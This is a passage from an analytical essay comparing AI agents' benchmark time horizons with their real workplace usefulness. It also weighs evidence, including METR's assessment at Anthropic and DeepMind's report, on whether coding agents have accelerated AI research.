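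$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1, as in the earlier example, completes 80% of 30-minute tasks. If 15% of requests are impossible, it reaches 80% only on tasks of 7.5 minutes or less. The length at which it succeeds half the time falls much less, from two hours to 84 minutes. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any task length. An 80% horizon measured on real work therefore depends as much on the requests as on the agent. Naam's adjustment tries to correct for this in the OpenAI figure, but the nine-minute figure for Google is uncorrected.

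The mix of tasks also changes, because researchers choose what to delegate, whereas METR gives every model the same tasks. As agents improve, researchers may give them harder or vaguer work of the same nominal length, which would hide some of the progress. They may also learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, which would exaggerate it. OpenAI warned that such changes could affect its figures, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The same report gives a 29% success rate for making environments to train and evaluate models, so OpenAI's agents were still poor at building the kind of tasks that agentic reinforcement learning depends on.

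The benchmark extrapolation still doesn't hold for everyday work. Someone who reads "an eight-hour horizon at 80%" and gives an agent a day of ordinary research will usually be disappointed. The workplace figures are a better guide to how agents handle a busy person's request, while the benchmark is more useful for comparing models on identical, clearly stated problems.

### Work that people would use

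Some newer tests measure whether anyone would accept the agent's work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real, paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 thirteen months later, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

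The odds of acceptable work thus rose about 27-fold in just over a year. That rise is hard to explain if agents have only become better at passing tests, because a client's project has no hidden tests to pass. The index doesn't show which training produced the improvement, and because it began in late 2025, it can't show whether progress was slower before 2024.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it, the standard that METR applied by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The score can't be compared with METR's acceptance rates because the tasks differ from those in SWE-bench Verified, and there is no long series of scores from which to estimate growth.

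Even acceptable code saves no time if the developer spends longer prompting and checking than writing it would have taken. METR tested this in 2025 by having 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in their own projects, randomly allowing or forbidding AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR notes that the best models of the time could already complete 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own, and that rejected patches make the slowdown a little less surprising. The developers also knew their code extremely well, which left less for an AI to add.

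METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, suggested that AI sped developers up rather than slowing them down. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now needed an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, and that interval also included zero. But many developers had become unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit, and METR decided that it needed a different design.

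### A gap in level and a difference in growth

If real tasks are harder than benchmark tasks by a constant factor, usefulness grows as fast as benchmark performance but lags behind it. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every 3.6 months, agents could do in the workplace about 18 months from now what they can do on a benchmark today. A widening gap would be worse, because some of the benchmark gains would never carry over to the workplace.

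Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check by fitting METR's curve to the two success rates in each month. The fit treats tasks of two to four hours as 2.8 hours long and tasks of four to eight hours as 5.7 hours long, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

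| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changes. Both results are calculated from the same four numbers, and they differ because success now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. Agents have improved most on the long tasks, but the curve implies that they still fail many short ones. The 80% values are extrapolated to tasks far shorter than the two-hour tasks in the data, so their agreement with Naam's estimate is partly luck. If the slope is fixed at METR's average for its own tasks, the horizon grows at the same rate for every success rate and doubles every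 three to four months.

Naam is therefore right that high reliability at work is far below the benchmark trend and may be improving slowly. But growth at 50% reliability, which METR's headline trend uses, looks broadly similar inside OpenAI. A more exact comparison isn't possible, because the data cover only seven months and the mix of tasks changed. Flawed tests, rejected patches and vague requests reduce useful work by a large factor, but so far there is only weak evidence that this factor is growing.

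Only benchmarks show that progress accelerated in 2024, because nobody measured how useful the agents of 2023 were in the same way as later ones. OpenAI's workplace series begins in 2026, the Remote Labor Index in October 2025, and METR's study of maintainers with a model from June 2024.

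## Have coding agents sped up AI research itself?

Training a model on software tasks improves that model directly, but it can also speed up AI progress indirectly. AI companies use the resulting coding agents to write code and run experiments, and the faster research leads to better models sooner. The improvement need not be in software, because a coding agent can also help build a set of maths problems or find a fault in a pretraining run.

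AI companies use these agents a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It's much harder to say how much the agents have sped up research.

### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Researchers spend four of them writing code, three waiting for experiments to finish on shared chips, and three deciding what to try and interpreting results. If agents make the coding eight times as fast, it takes half a week, and the whole project takes 6.5 weeks. Research is then only about 1.5 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would take six weeks, a speed-up of 1.7. In general, if coding takes up a share $f$ of the time and becomes $s$ times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

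$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

The formula assumes that researchers keep working in the same way, but they work differently when code takes less effort to write. Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast quotes an Anthropic researcher who said that people had discovered promising directions only because they could give Claude ten ideas and see what worked. Agents can therefore save some of the time researchers spent choosing which ideas to try, although trying more ideas also means more experiments waiting for chips.

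In the ten-week example, a researcher finishes 1.5 times as many projects a year and so ships about 1.5 times as much code. Anthropic's eightfold figure must mean that each project now uses much more code, that other steps have become faster too, or both. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line is as useful as before, coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Agents may write more lines than a person would for the same job.

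Doubling every researcher's output still wouldn't double progress, since progress also depends on chips for experiments and training. Estimates of this effect differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress, and attributes a figure of about eight to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had suggested that it would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview, or about 40. If progress follows a power of labour speed, these guesses imply the following:

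| Labour speed-up needed to double progress | Progress if staff are 4 times as fast | Progress if staff are 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 8 times | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 40 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

Better models can then speed up research further, creating a feedback loop. Wu et al. (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the loop's strength depends on the product of its elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one step changes when the step before it changes by 1%. If making AI 10% better makes research 8% faster, and making research 10% faster makes the next models 5% better, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. An initial improvement of 10% then leads to another 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of about 17%. If the product were above one, each gain would be bigger than the last. Wu et al. conclude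 from a rough calculation with existing data that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves but seem to be getting stronger.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 key employees. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models; data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute; and figures for the company's spending on running agents.

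METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider because it also reflects doubts about the index.

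An earlier estimate, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training these three models between July and October 2026.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of compute has grown each year, including before October 2025. METR's best guess is that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, then without AI assistance Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

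Some of the evidence for the 80% is public. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's figures show that early in 2026 Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish, and that by August it did about a quarter, with people supervising. Claude still helped mostly as an assistant to researchers.

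Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, those who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considers this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

In a survey at OpenAI, researchers said what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. OpenAI reports that the median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If 60% of a team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and losing 40% of its staff may reduce a team's output by less than 40%, but asking people what they would give up probably produces more careful answers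 than a Slack poll.

### How solid is the doubling?

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR describing a full report of about 100 pages, which Anthropic then edited for publication. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together.

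The index could exaggerate the acceleration because it focuses on tasks that are easy to check, but an index can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that maths scores haven't accelerated much, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

METR warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the true earlier rate was a quarter higher than the one METR used, the speed-up falls from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. The acceleration also looks smaller when METR compares Anthropic's progress with that of other companies rather than with its own earlier rate. Anthropic may partly have been catching up, or it may have tuned its models less to the benchmarks than its rivals.

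Toby Ord interprets the scores differently. He finds that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before, after allowing for a single jump from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview. A year at 1.4 times the old pace plus the six-month Mythos jump adds up to 1.9 years of progress.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that it interviewed the researchers behind the gains it could identify in Mythos and confirmed that the AI models of the time had not significantly helped them. Mythos appeared six months into the period that METR calls accelerated, so at least some of the acceleration had a cause other than help from AI models. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, because its 80% figure applies to October 2026 and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

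Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, replies to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main evidence, only the part that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. It also repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models, and nearly always found a factor of about two. These checks can show that the slope doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark, but not whether it came from a jump or a lasting change of pace. The three later models matter more for that question. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos and no other change, but that the unreleased models make this explanation hard to defend.

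Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR's finding on training compute only partly answers them, because Anthropic also needs chips to run experiments and agents, and more chips for either purpose could speed up its research. At list prices, the most active tenth of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day in October. Giving agents more work also means spending more on compute, so AI assistance and spending overlap as explanations for faster progress.

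*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists other possible interpretations, including a one-time jump, models tuned to the metrics, and a shift of training compute towards reinforcement learning. If Anthropic moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning on software tasks, its scores could rise faster even if total training compute kept growing at the same rate. The acceleration would then come from the training rather than from agents helping researchers. METR could consider this possibility because it saw compute figures for each kind of training, but the public can't repeat the comparison.

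Anthropic's position has moved towards METR's. Its safety policy sets a threshold for when AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August, the company wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures and said the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since told investors it has crossed the threshold, a judgement based partly on what it expects from its next models.

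### Google's smaller numbers

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in an October 2026 safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon that it had found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but agents handled only 11.9% of changes without human work in September, up from 7.5% in April. DeepMind also asked 12 senior managers and specialists, who said that people were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why training runs had gone wrong.

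DeepMind tracks its progress with an index built from 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 afterwards. That is 1.3 times as fast, but the difference isn't statistically significant. With only about half a year of data after April, DeepMind could easily have missed a modest acceleration. The lower figure that METR considers plausible for Anthropic is also 1.3. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributes to more investment and computing power rather than to help from AI.

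DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident six weeks later in a Financial Times interview, summarised in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. He credited advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop their successors, with speeding up development and producing recent performance gains. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that Google intends to keep people in charge of the process.

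The situation may have changed since then, because Google released another model, Neon, in November. But neither account of the interview includes a measurement to compare with the October figures, and the head of a company competing for customers has a reason to say its progress is accelerating. The October report is better evidence, although it is already somewhat out of date.

### What agents achieve on their own

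Company figures mix the work of people and agents. To test agents alone, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which agents and people achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to beat people on smaller budgets, because they quickly find the easy improvements, and then fall behind as the budget grows. Beyond the horizon, a company would do better to spend all the money on people.

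METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The contest resembles real AI research in some ways, and Muon, a training algorithm invented for it, is now widely used. But the model is tiny and a full training run takes under two minutes, so checking an idea takes far less computing time than it would at a leading company.

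Two frequent contributors told METR that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. METR then ran agents starting from a record of 85.56 seconds, set in March 2026, and spent more than $10,000 in total. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. At the human contributors' rate, $3,000 pays for a 1.2% improvement, or about one second.

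GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvements. Training times vary randomly from run to run, and the models' apparent gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, though a maintainer would have accepted only about 70% of even the best models' contributions. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, partly because METR gave the agents constant access to many chips. METR doesn't think a more efficient setup would change the horizons dramatically.

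A company can't double its gain by running the same agent again. METR compares this to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, a second agent of the same kind finds most of those apples gone, while a person with a ladder can keep picking. This may be why agents can be cheap and useful for many small jobs without replacing researchers.

These results are compatible with METR's findings at Anthropic. The speedrun measured agents working alone, whereas Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant. A person who picks the direction and lets an agent do the coding might outperform either alone. METR also ran its test in or before July, with older models.

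More recent models do better at a related task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models in a version of the contest focused on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters. Claude Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap the leaderboard measures, and Opus 4.8 closed 39%. About half of Fable 5's gain came after the first 24 hours, so it kept finding improvements for longer than the apple-picking picture might suggest. The leaderboard doesn't compare these results with the price of human work, so it doesn't provide an expenditure horizon. Newer models may also have seen some of the published records in training.

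### Why agents can't explain 2024

Coding agents arrived too late to have caused a break in the trend in 2024. Anthropic's history of its own work dates them to 2025–2026, and describes people in 2023–2025 using chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the results into text editors. Research also takes months to affect a released model, so AI could have caused a break between April and October 2024 only by speeding up research substantially in 2023 or early 2024.

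The coding tools available at the time of the supposed break probably weren't good enough to speed up AI research. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. When they used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those models were at least as recent as the ones available at the time of the break. AI researchers may have benefited more than the developers in the trial, but probably not by enough to matter.

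Epoch AI estimated that progress on its index became 90% faster in 2024. Faster coding alone could not have sped up the ten-week project that much. If chatbots had made coding 20% faster, the project would have taken about 9.3 weeks, a speed-up of only 7%. Even instant coding would have made the research 67% faster.

### Dividing the credit after 2025

After late 2025, the indirect effect may be large enough to distort any estimate of what software training contributed. METR's 80% is a share for all AI use, not just for reinforcement learning on software tasks. The share due to that training depends on how useful agents would be without it. If they would give researchers a quarter of their current help, the training accounts for three quarters of the 80%, or 60% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If they would give three quarters of their current help, it accounts for only 20%. Nobody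 has published a measurement that would narrow this range.

Coding agents also help build the environments used to train later models. Badertdinov and colleagues used an agent to install thousands of projects for their training environments, a job that would have taken people far longer. When a 2026 model improves because it trained on more environments, part of that gain comes from the agents that helped build them. The gain is then both a direct effect of software training and an indirect effect of earlier software training.

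The experiment with four copies of one base model wouldn't solve this problem. All four copies would start from pretraining that agents had helped improve, and the copy with software training would also use environments and algorithms that agents had helped develop. Comparing the copies would show what the latest round of training added, but not how much the earlier agents had sped up the base model's development.
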